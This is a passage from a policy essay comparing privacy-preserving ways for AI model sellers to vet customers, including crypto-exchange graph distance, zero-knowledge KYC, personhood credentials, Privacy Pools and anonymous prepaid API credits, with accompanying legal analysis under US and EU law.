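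Both appeals courts had stressed that using an exchange requires an "affirmative act" by the customer, but the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since weakened that argument. The Court rejected it for phone-location records held by Google, because nearly everything people do on a phone requires such an act. But the Court also repeated that bank records reveal far less than location records, and the National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) notes that it did not expressly overrule the third-party doctrine. Police can therefore probably still get exchange records with a subpoena.

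Courts may protect prompts more than payments. The Supreme Court compared location records to emails and photos, which people reasonably see as their own even when a company stores them. A prompt is more like an email than a bank statement. If courts extend this reasoning to prompts, police will generally need a warrant to read Ana's prompts but only a subpoena to get her name from the exchange. These rulings all interpret the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits searches by the government but doesn't stop a private company from reading the ledger.

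### European law on wallets and scores

European privacy law does bind companies. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether this includes pseudonymised data. An EU agency had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some to the advisory firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The court held that such data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, since a recipient may have no effective way to identify the people concerned. Chiara's *Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (2025) analyses the judgment. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but the rules for companies define personal data in the same way.

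A researcher who measures distances between millions of nameless wallets might therefore not be handling personal data. An AI seller usually would be, because it can match Ana's wallet to her account. It would have to tell her that it was scoring the wallet and let her see the data. The court also held that the agency had to inform people before it sent anything to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. By the same logic, an exchange that supplied attestations to AI companies would have to tell its customers, even if the AI companies couldn't identify them.

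Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions affect them significantly. There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the company must then let the person contest the result and have a human review it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The firm that keeps the list of wallets, as well as the AI seller, could therefore have duties under Article 22.

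Much would depend on what the customer loses. A student who can't try a chatbot is hardly affected, while a freelancer who can't do paid work without the model has a stronger case. The European Commission proposed amending the definition of personal data and Article 22 in November 2025, so the details may change.

### Fewer copies of the passport

The best privacy argument for the score is that it reduces the number of places a passport can leak from. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, makes a similar argument to US regulators in its *Comment to FinCEN and OFAC on PPSI AML/CFT and Sanctions Program Requirements*. It argues that companies that issue dollar-backed coins become more valuable targets as they keep more sensitive information. It cites a 2025 report that found criminals increasingly prefer details that stay the same for years, such as social security numbers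 and driving licences, to card numbers, which a bank can replace.

Suppose each company that stores Ana's passport has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If her exchange and an AI company's identity checker both have a copy, the chance of a leak is about 4%. If the AI company accepts her distance from the exchange instead, only the exchange has a copy, and the chance is 2%.

The remaining copy isn't safe either. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including images of identity documents and transaction histories. A thief with both could link a customer's identity to a wallet, then use the ledger to see what that customer had bought.

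### Honest people who are far from an exchange

Some honest people are far from an exchange because they earn their coins. Harper received most of his Bitcoin as pay for consulting. If a client pays a consultant like him from a private wallet, the consultant's wallet is at least two hops from an exchange until an exchange pays it directly, even if both people pay their taxes.

Others avoid exchanges on purpose. The Fifth Circuit declined to protect exchange records partly because Bitcoin users can keep a high level of privacy by dealing without an intermediary. A distance score would count that choice against them, so privacy-minded customers would have to choose between an exchange whose records the government can obtain and a worse score from an AI seller.

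Some people can't buy from an approved exchange because none accepts customers where they live. Suppose a trader in such a place has an account with an approved exchange abroad, withdraws coins to a wallet and sells them for cash to 200 neighbours. All 200 are two hops from the exchange, so they fail a one-hop test. They may also have no bank card that works abroad, which may be why they wanted to pay for AI with cryptocurrency.

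Circle doesn't break down its results by country, so the size of this problem is unknown. Economists can estimate a wallet's region, partly from the language of any name its owner has registered for it. A seller testing the score could use similar estimates to compare failure rates between regions. The burden seems to fall more on people with little money, since Circle's published figures show that wallets that have never held more than $1,000 in USDC fail more often than large ones.

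### Payments that nobody asked for

In August 2022 the US Treasury put the mixer Tornado Cash and 45 related Ethereum addresses on its sanctions list. It alleged that Lazarus Group, a hacking collective backed by North Korea, had used the mixer to launder more than $455 million, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Opens Door for Tornado Cash Users to Potentially Withdraw Funds*. Somebody then began sending small sums from Tornado Cash to strangers' wallets, a practice known as dusting. Owners of ordinary wallets can't refuse a payment, so the recipients now had a direct link to a sanctioned service. Some financial apps blocked them, according to a news report cited in *OFAC FAQ 1078*, a commentary on the Treasury's guidance.

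In September the Treasury confirmed that its rules technically applied to people who had received these payments. They were supposed to report the money as blocked property, as Ropes & Gray's *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions* explains. But the Treasury would not prioritize enforcement against recipients with no other link to sanctions, according to Willkie (2022). A federal appeals court ruled against the sanctions in November 2024, and the Treasury lifted them in March 2025.

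The episode is a problem for the idea that users should check coins before accepting them, because a checking service can't help someone who had no chance to refuse. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that if cheap checking services were widely available, people who received tainted coins would be less convincing when they claimed good faith. Their argument is reasonable for a shop that chooses which payments to take.

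Distance from an exchange is much less open to this kind of abuse, because an extra payment can shorten a wallet's distance but never lengthen it. A stranger could make Ana look better by sending her $10 from an exchange, but couldn't make her look worse. Circle says it gave the links in its graph a direction because users control where they send money but not who sends money to them. However, it still counts the money they receive.

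For the same reason, dealing with people who are far from exchanges doesn't worsen Ana's score. The strictest version of the plan by Aldasoro and colleagues would be harsher, and L33tz, in *Bank of International Settlements Paper Proposes Self-KYC For Non-Custodial Wallets*, describes a resulting culture of self-policing in which people refuse coins from anyone who hasn't passed an identity check. Even under milder versions, Aldasoro and colleagues expect that dollar-backed coins with a dubious history could trade at a discount, so an innocent holder might get less than a dollar for each.

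But a seller that combined distance with a sanctions check would bring back the dusting problem. Sellers that take cryptocurrency may already use such checks, so they would need to ignore small payments that the customer didn't ask for.

### Appealing against a missing link

A person flagged for a link to a crime can dispute the flag. For example, someone who received money from the mixer Tornado Cash could point out that the sum was tiny and unrequested, and that they had never used the mixer themselves. But a person flagged because no exchange has ever paid their wallet has no accusation to rebut. Their record may be accurate, and an honest customer's record may look just like a criminal's.

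The customer can argue that the list is wrong, since exchanges often use wallets that outsiders haven't labelled. If Ana did withdraw coins from an exchange, she could show the seller the exchange's confirmation message, and the seller could correct her score. To know which payment to look for, she would need the seller to tell her that it had found no link and which exchanges it recognised. If an outside firm kept the list private, she would also need a way to make that firm correct the list.

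If the list is right, she can only supply what is missing. She could open an exchange account, show her passport there and withdraw $10, or show her passport to the AI seller. Either way, she has to pass the identity check that the score was supposed to spare her. A neighbour whom no approved exchange will accept has only the second option. European law may require a human reviewer, but that wouldn't help much unless the seller let the reviewer accept other evidence, such as a long record of ordinary use or a reference from an employer.

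### Asking for more instead of refusing

Document checks exclude people too. Some have no passport, and others fail because of a blurred photograph. A good score can be easier to get. If no exchange will accept someone, a friend with an account can withdraw coins to that person's wallet, which is then one hop from the exchange, though a fraudster can do the same.

A poor score doesn't have to mean refusal, as Circle points out, and Aldasoro and colleagues suggest "further scrutiny" for some patterns. If a seller would otherwise ask everyone for a passport, using the score is clearly better for customers near an exchange, who wouldn't have to show one. Customers further away would have to show a passport either way, but the seller might also see their payment history.

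The comparison looks worse for a distance rule if the seller now asks only a few customers for documents, as Anthropic says it does. At Circle's rates, the rule would flag 44% of ordinary large wallets, so the seller could end up asking for passports from many honest people it would never have asked otherwise.

Accepting a deposit in place of documents would protect privacy, but the people most likely to need this option would find it hardest to pay. A refundable $200 deposit is trivial for someone with $100,000 in a wallet, but someone with $50 can't pay it. The seller could instead give distant customers a small spending limit with no deposit or documents. This would let in people who are poor or badly served by exchanges, but a fraudster could get the same limit again with every new wallet.

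## Which other checks avoid collecting identity, and how do they compare?

A short distance from an exchange is useful because the exchange has probably already checked the customer. But a seller who counts hops is only inferring this from payments, and the inference fails if the exchange's checks were lax or someone else is using the wallet. A business that has checked a customer could instead state this in a signed attestation. With modern cryptography, the customer can prove to an AI seller that she holds such an attestation without revealing her name, and the seller can recognise her when she returns.

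### How a bank can vouch for a customer without naming her

Suppose Ana, the translator, wants an account with an AI seller that trusts her bank. The messages could follow a design that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) sketch in *Personhood credentials*:

1. Ana's phone picks a long random number, her secret, and calculates a second number from it, her public key. Nobody can work backwards from the key to the secret.
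2. The bank checks Ana's passport and confirms that she hasn't registered a key before. It adds her key to a list of "people whose passports we have checked" and signs the list.
3. When Ana visits the seller, it sends her phone its own name and a random number for that visit.
4. The phone replies with a code and a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is "I know a secret whose key is on the bank's list, and I made this code from that secret and your name."
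5. The seller checks the proof and the bank's signature, then looks up the code. It opens an account if the code is new, logs Ana in if she already has one, and turns her away if it has banned that code.

The code is

code = hash(secret, seller's name)

A hash function always scrambles the same input into the same result, and nobody can practically reverse it. Ana's code is therefore the same on every visit to this seller, but another seller gets an unrelated code because its name is different. The random number in step 3 stops a thief from reusing a recorded reply.

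| Who | What they learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Ana's name, her passport details and her public key | Which sellers she uses, and when |
| The seller | That the bank has checked this customer, and whether she has visited before | Her name and her public key |
| A second seller | The same, with a different code | Whether she uses the first seller |
| The bank and the first seller together | That the customer is someone on the bank's list | Which person on the list she is |

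If the list has 200,000 keys, Ana could be any of 200,000 people. If it covers only the bank's customers in one small town, she is much easier to identify. She also loses her anonymity if she pays with a card in her own name or mentions herself in a prompt.

### One credential for each person

Adler and colleagues use this design for a "personhood credential", which certifies only that the holder is a real person who hasn't already received one from the same issuer. They wrote mainly about websites overrun by fake accounts. An AI system can write like a person and increasingly look like one on a video call, but it can't present a passport in person at an office, and it has no known way to forge the cryptography.

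An issuer has to make sure that each applicant is new. It can rely on an existing document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or people who vouch for the applicant. If it uses tax numbers, it can record which numbers have been used without recording which key each person registered.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers to exist so that no single one can shut a person out. One person could then hold several credentials, but not an unlimited number. The seller in the earlier example let each near wallet spend $500 a month, so someone with ten wallets could spend $5,000. If the seller instead accepted credentials from three issuers and limited each credential to $500, that person could spend at most $1,500 a month without borrowing or stealing someone else's credential. A ban would also be harder to evade, because a new account would produce the same code.

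Coverage is a problem. Worldcoin, which scans irises, had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. (Three of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed Worldcoin. The paper discloses the connection and doesn't endorse any particular system.)

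Personhood credentials also lack the traceability that made Circle's score a deterrent. If the credentials work as intended, the issuer and the seller can't identify a user even by combining their records, so although the seller can ban a criminal, it can't help the police find him.

### Zero-knowledge KYC keeps a name in reserve

Pauwels (2021), in *zkKYC*, proposed a way to hide customers' identities from the businesses they deal with while letting a justified investigation uncover them. Duffie, Olowookere and Veneris (2025) recommended this kind of approach for dollar-backed coins in their *Comment in Response to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Advanced Notice*. A government agency or authorised financial firm checks a user's identity and keeps the personal details. The user's wallet then attaches proof of the check to each payment. If a payment looks suspicious, the authorities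 automatically receive its details but not the payer's name. To get the name from the agency or firm that holds it, they need enough evidence that the payment broke the rules, though the comment leaves open how much a court should require.

An AI version could add Ana's customer number to her proof, encrypted so that only her bank can read it. The seller would store the encrypted number, and police with a warrant could have the bank decrypt it. Ana would be easier to find than the owner of a wallet one hop from an exchange, because the bank could name the credential's holder, whereas the exchange could name only the person who withdrew the coins. But she would have less privacy than with a personhood credential, because if the seller gave the bank all its encrypted numbers, the bank could work out which of its customers used the service.

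Deciding when to reveal a name would be harder for AI than for payments. According to Duffie and colleagues, software on a blockchain can currently handle only simple triggers, such as a payment above a set amount. No equally simple rule separates a request to repair software from a request to attack it.

The company human.tech already runs a zero-knowledge KYC system for cryptocurrency users. As El Damaty (2026) describes it in *Zero-Knowledge KYC*, an outside processor checks a person's government document and screens them against sanctions lists. The person can then prove single facts to other businesses, such as that they are over 18 or not a US person. Independent operators hold shares of the encrypted identity, and none can read it. For now, the Holonym Foundation alone decides whether to open a record, under published conditions and a daily limit.

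El Damaty advises regulators to "keep the obligation, drop the identity store". This system doesn't quite do that, since the processor sees the documents and encrypted records remain. El Damaty acknowledges that these records will need new encryption before quantum computers can break the current kind. But the businesses that rely on the system hold no passports that a thief could steal.

Proof of a single fact, such as citizenship, could also meet a need that graph distance can't. Under the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans who proved their citizenship this way, if the government had accepted such proofs and enough customers had held them. The November chip rule would be harder to satisfy, because the attestation would have to cover a company's ultimate parent, and a data centre that must carry out "robust due diligence" may need to see the underlying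 evidence.

A customer may want to prove that a number is high enough without revealing the exact number. Kravitz and Halverson do this with repeated hashing in *Course-Correct to DeFi Lacking Default Deficiency*. In a simplified version, a bank that has known Ana for seven years picks a random value, hashes it seven times, publishes the result and gives her the starting value. To prove that the bank has known her for at least five years, she hashes the starting value twice and sends the result to the seller. The seller hashes that five more times and gets the published value. She can't prove eight years, because she would have to reverse a hash.

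Kravitz and Halverson give each user one pseudonym that stays the same across wallets and the firms that run the checks, to stop people from escaping a bad reputation. AI sellers that used such a pseudonym could share bans, but they could also combine everything they knew about each user.

### Proving that money came from an approved source

A seller that takes cryptocurrency can see the earlier payments of Ana's wallet. *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (Buterin, Illum and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Privacy Pools that hides this history without helping thieves. Many people deposit coins in a common pool and later withdraw them to new wallets, as they would with a mixer. Each person can also prove that their deposit belongs to an approved set, without showing which deposit it was.

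Each depositor keeps a secret number s, from which they calculate two others:

coin ID = hash(s + 1)

nullifier = hash(s + 2)

The blockchain records the coin ID at deposit and the nullifier at withdrawal. Only someone who knows s can link the two, but everyone can see if a nullifier appears twice, so nobody can withdraw the same coin twice. The user proves that the coin ID appears in two Merkle trees, one holding all deposits and the other only the approved ones. Circle tested the Merkle tree structure for its list of wallets.

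Suppose Alice, Bob, Carl and David deposit honest money, and Eve deposits coins publicly known to be stolen. The first four each prove that their withdrawal came from the set of four honest deposits. Eve can only use a set that includes her own deposit, so she can't give the same proof, and observers can tell that her withdrawal is the stolen money even though she has revealed nothing.

Most users would choose a set maintained by a specialist firm. One firm might add each deposit after seven days unless it had found a link to a crime. A group of banks could instead include only their own customers' deposits. A withdrawal would then show that one of the banks had checked the depositor, without revealing who the depositor was. An AI seller would learn roughly what it is supposed to learn from a one-hop score, without seeing the payment history. But the bank's check would still apply only to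 the depositor, who might have passed the new wallet to somebody else.

Sets that exclude only known criminals are weaker because a thief can first move stolen coins to a new address that nobody has flagged, as Kavousi, Seres and Wang (2026) point out in *Proof of Source of Funds*. Their method is the closest to a private version of graph distance. The buyer's computer finds a chain of payments from an approved source, such as an exchange that checks identities, to the payment she wants to make, and proves that the chain exists without showing the addresses on it.

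The proof has to meet six conditions:

- Every payment is on the ledger, and no payment appears twice in the proof.
- The first sender is on the approved list.
- Whoever sends each later payment received the one before it.
- The payments happened in that order.
- Nobody passed on more approved money than they had received.
- The proof applies only to the payment the buyer is now making.

In the paper's example, a wallet receives 10 and 20 coins from approved sources and 50 from an unapproved one. Its owner can leave out the 50 and still prove that approved coins cover a payment of 25, because they total 30. Being able to leave out coins would also protect people from unwanted payments like those that followed the Tornado Cash sanctions. The test system took about 1.8 seconds to add each payment to a proof, so a chain of five would take about nine seconds. Checking the proof took about 1.5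 milliseconds, regardless of the chain's length.

The six conditions don't support the paper's claim that the proof "guarantees the legitimacy of the funds". If Ana withdraws coins from an exchange and a thief steals them from her wallet, the chain from the exchange to Ana to the thief meets all six. A scam victim's payment to the scammer straight from an exchange also meets them. The method accepts a chain of any length, so the current owner could be many hops from anyone the exchange can name. A seller could limit the number of hops, but the result would be Circle's score with better privacy and the same problem with scammers.

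### Prepaid credits with a penalty for cheating

In February 2026 Davide Crapis of the Ethereum Foundation and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to pay for AI models anonymously. Their proposal, *ZK API Usage Credits*, describes a customer who deposits $100 once and then makes hundreds of requests. The seller knows that each request has been paid for but can't link the requests to the customer or to each other.

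Requests vary in cost, so each one first reserves a maximum amount. The seller then issues a signed refund for whatever the customer didn't use. The tickets count up from zero, and to use ticket number i she proves in zero knowledge that

(i + 1) × maximum cost ≤ deposit + refunds so far

A participant in the *ZK API Usage Credits* discussion reported needing more than $5 available for requests that cost about a cent on average. With a $100 deposit and a $5 maximum charge per request, a customer would run out after 20 requests without refunds, but could make about 9,500 if $4.99 were refunded each time.

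To stop customers from using a ticket twice, each request includes one point on a straight line:

y = k + a × x

Here k is the customer's secret key, a is a number she derives from k and the ticket number, and x is a hash of the request's text. One point doesn't reveal k, because many lines pass through it. If she uses the same ticket for two different requests, the seller gets two points on the same line and can calculate k. Anyone who knows k can take the deposit. For example, if k is 7 and a is 3, a request with x = 2 gives y = 13, and a second with x = 5 gives y = 22. The slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3, so k = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.

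This penalty protects the seller's income but doesn't stop someone who pays for every ticket from using the model to write malware. For such cases, Crapis and Buterin add a second deposit, which the seller can destroy if a request breaks its rules. The seller can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations, and outsiders can see how often it destroys deposits. The proposal doesn't explain how the contract would find the right deposit when the request carries only a code that nobody should be able to link to its owner.

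Participants in the discussion raised other problems. The initial deposit is a public payment, so an exchange may be able to tell which of its customers made it. A dishonest customer could use some of the service, then claim back their deposit before the seller collected its payment. The seller can also see how long each answer is and how quickly the model produced it, which may let it link requests from the same customer. One developer posted a working demonstration, but it left out the rate limits and the anonymous penalty.

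### Fake accounts have few real friends

Another way to find duplicates is to look at who knows whom. Adler and colleagues describe systems in which people already known to be genuine vouch for others. Related methods use friendships on a social network, on the assumption that a fraudster can create and interlink any number of fake accounts but can't persuade many real people to link to them.

Suppose 1,000 real accounts and 1,000 fake ones have ten links each, and only ten links join the two groups. An analyst starts at an account known to be real and repeatedly follows a random link. Each step from a real account has about a 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, chance of crossing to a fake one. After ten steps, the chance of being at a fake account is only about 1%, although half of all accounts are fake. Accounts that such walks rarely reach are suspicious.

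A hop count would do worse here than random walks, which account for how few routes lead to the fake accounts. One link to a real person puts a fake account one hop away from that person, and every fake account linked to that one is at most two hops away.

The method fails if real people accept links from strangers. If 1,000 links joined the groups instead of ten, a ten-step walk would end at a fake account about 45% of the time. The method also assumes that real people are well connected to each other, so a small, close-knit community with few outside friends can look like a group of fakes. Adler and colleagues note that one person with several separate social circles may be able to get a credential through each.

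Payments are a poor substitute for friendships in this method, because a fraudster can cheaply link each of his wallets to an exchange. An AI seller would therefore need customers to vouch for each other, but many customers have no friends or colleagues who use the same service.

### Which needs each check meets

The table compares the methods with distance from an exchange, using the five facts a seller may need.

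| Check | Accountability | Group membership | Duplicate accounts | Total use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from an exchange | An exchange may know who withdrew the coins | No | No | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge KYC | Yes, if the issuer can recover the name | Yes, for facts the issuer checked | Yes, if each person gets one credential | Yes, at one seller | No |
| Privacy Pools, with a set of bank customers | A bank knows the depositor, but the proof hides which one | Only if the set is limited to the group | No, unless the set limits deposits per person | No | No |
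| Proof of source of funds | No | No | No | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Bans, but no name | Only if the issuer serves a single group | Yes, up to one account per issuer | Yes, at one seller | No |
| Anonymous prepaid credits | A deposit at risk, but no name | No | No | Only for each deposit | No |
| Social links | No | No | Some | No | No |

Zero-knowledge KYC meets the most needs because the issuer has seen the customer's documents and can attest to whatever it checked. This advantage over graph distance doesn't depend on the cryptography. For a seller that must exclude foreigners, a plain signed statement that a customer is a US citizen is more useful than any count of hops from a verified intermediary.

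The codes let a seller add up one person's use of its own service but not of others. Cloud companies that wanted to enforce a shared limit could all use the same name when they asked for a code. Each customer would then have one code across the group, which would make it easier to catch somebody who split a training run between three companies. The companies would also learn who else served each customer.

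None of the methods reveals what a customer intends to do, though an attestation can provide some information about the customer's work. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read a person's authenticated records, such as bank data or emails, and issue a credential based on them. They tested it by using financial data to assess expertise in a product. An AI seller could perhaps ask for a similar credential from people who say they work in computer security. But applicants might manipulate their records to mislead the model, a threat the researchers study, and a real security expert can still carry out an attack.

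Breckenridge and colleagues also note that decentralised credential systems have seen limited deployment. Some of the groundwork exists. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites EU rules for digital identity wallets and an October 2026 draft standard for showing digital credentials to websites. Until such credentials are common, a seller that required one would turn most customers away.

### Bad issuers and borrowed credentials

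All methods that use issuers depend on how well the issuers check people. Before KuCoin required identification, it could have signed statements about its customers, but these would have been no stronger evidence about them than a one-hop connection to one of its wallets. Unlike a payment, an honest attestation can at least record what the issuer checked and when.

A corrupt issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist. An auditor who found 1.2 million keys at a bank with a million customers would know something was wrong, but a few hundred extra keys could go unnoticed. Adler and colleagues also warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics. Adding issuers gives those critics other places to apply, but it also lets each fraudster collect more credentials.

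People may also lend or sell credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand over the account, unless services limit what each credential can do. Resellers of AI access would be likely buyers. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation that found resellers already get cheap access by abusing free trials or, sometimes, using stolen credit cards.

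With one account per credential, a reseller would need a new person for each account. If people charged $20 to lend their credentials, the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to the three Chinese laboratories would have cost $480,000. A large company could pay that, though finding so many lenders would be hard. The risk of a ban would deter lenders who use Claude themselves, but not those who never will. Lenders would have more to fear if an investigator could recover names, but the police would first reach the lender rather than the person who used the account.

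A short distance from an exchange is even easier to lend, because a friend can make one small withdrawal to somebody else's wallet without giving anything up. Cryptographers are trying to make credentials harder to share. *Clear Human Web* cites a paper on one design for non-transferable tokens, whose title begins "No Honor Among Crooks".

### Replacing a lost credential

If a thief steals Ana's phone, the bank should cancel her credential. Duffie and colleagues suggest that issuers regularly publish a list of valid certificates and that users prove theirs is on the latest list. With a daily list, the thief could use Ana's credential for up to a day.

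The bank can remove Ana's key only if it knows which key is hers. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no such record has to let credentials expire instead. If they last 30 days, a stolen one will work for another 15 days on average.

Replacements also interfere with bans. If Ana gets a new secret, her code at every seller changes. A banned customer could report his phone lost and return with a new code. The bank could prevent this by giving him his old secret again, but it would have to keep a copy, which would let it calculate his code at any seller. A limit of one replacement a year would be a reasonable compromise, though honest people who lost two phones within a year would have to wait.

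### Misuse spread over many requests

The more anonymous a customer's requests are, the harder it is to notice a pattern in them. Someone planning a break-in might ask 200 questions, each of which looks harmless. If every question carries the same code, the seller can read them together. With the anonymous credits of Crapis and Buterin, the seller can't link the questions and knows only that each was paid for. Anthropic stores text from the use of its strongest models to find such patterns, and that text would be much less useful if nobody could tell which requests belonged together.

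*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, counts sending requests without a user identifier as a defect in apps with many users, because it makes incidents harder to investigate. Crapis and Buterin see the lack of a link between a user's requests as the main benefit. A participant in the discussion described someone who asks a model about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. A seller that can link the two requests has a clue to where a dissident eats.

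In practice the anonymity might be incomplete. A chat program usually sends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the seller can link those requests. Timing and writing style may link others. But a careful attacker would start a new conversation for each question, and ordinary customers mostly wouldn't, so the seller might mainly link the requests of ordinary customers.

A seller could compromise by changing the codes every month. Buterin and colleagues suggest mixing the month into a code to limit how much each person can deposit, and an AI seller could calculate

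code = hash(secret, seller's name, month)

It could then look for patterns and enforce spending limits within each month without building a profile of Ana over several years. But someone it banned on 30 June would have a new code on 1 July.
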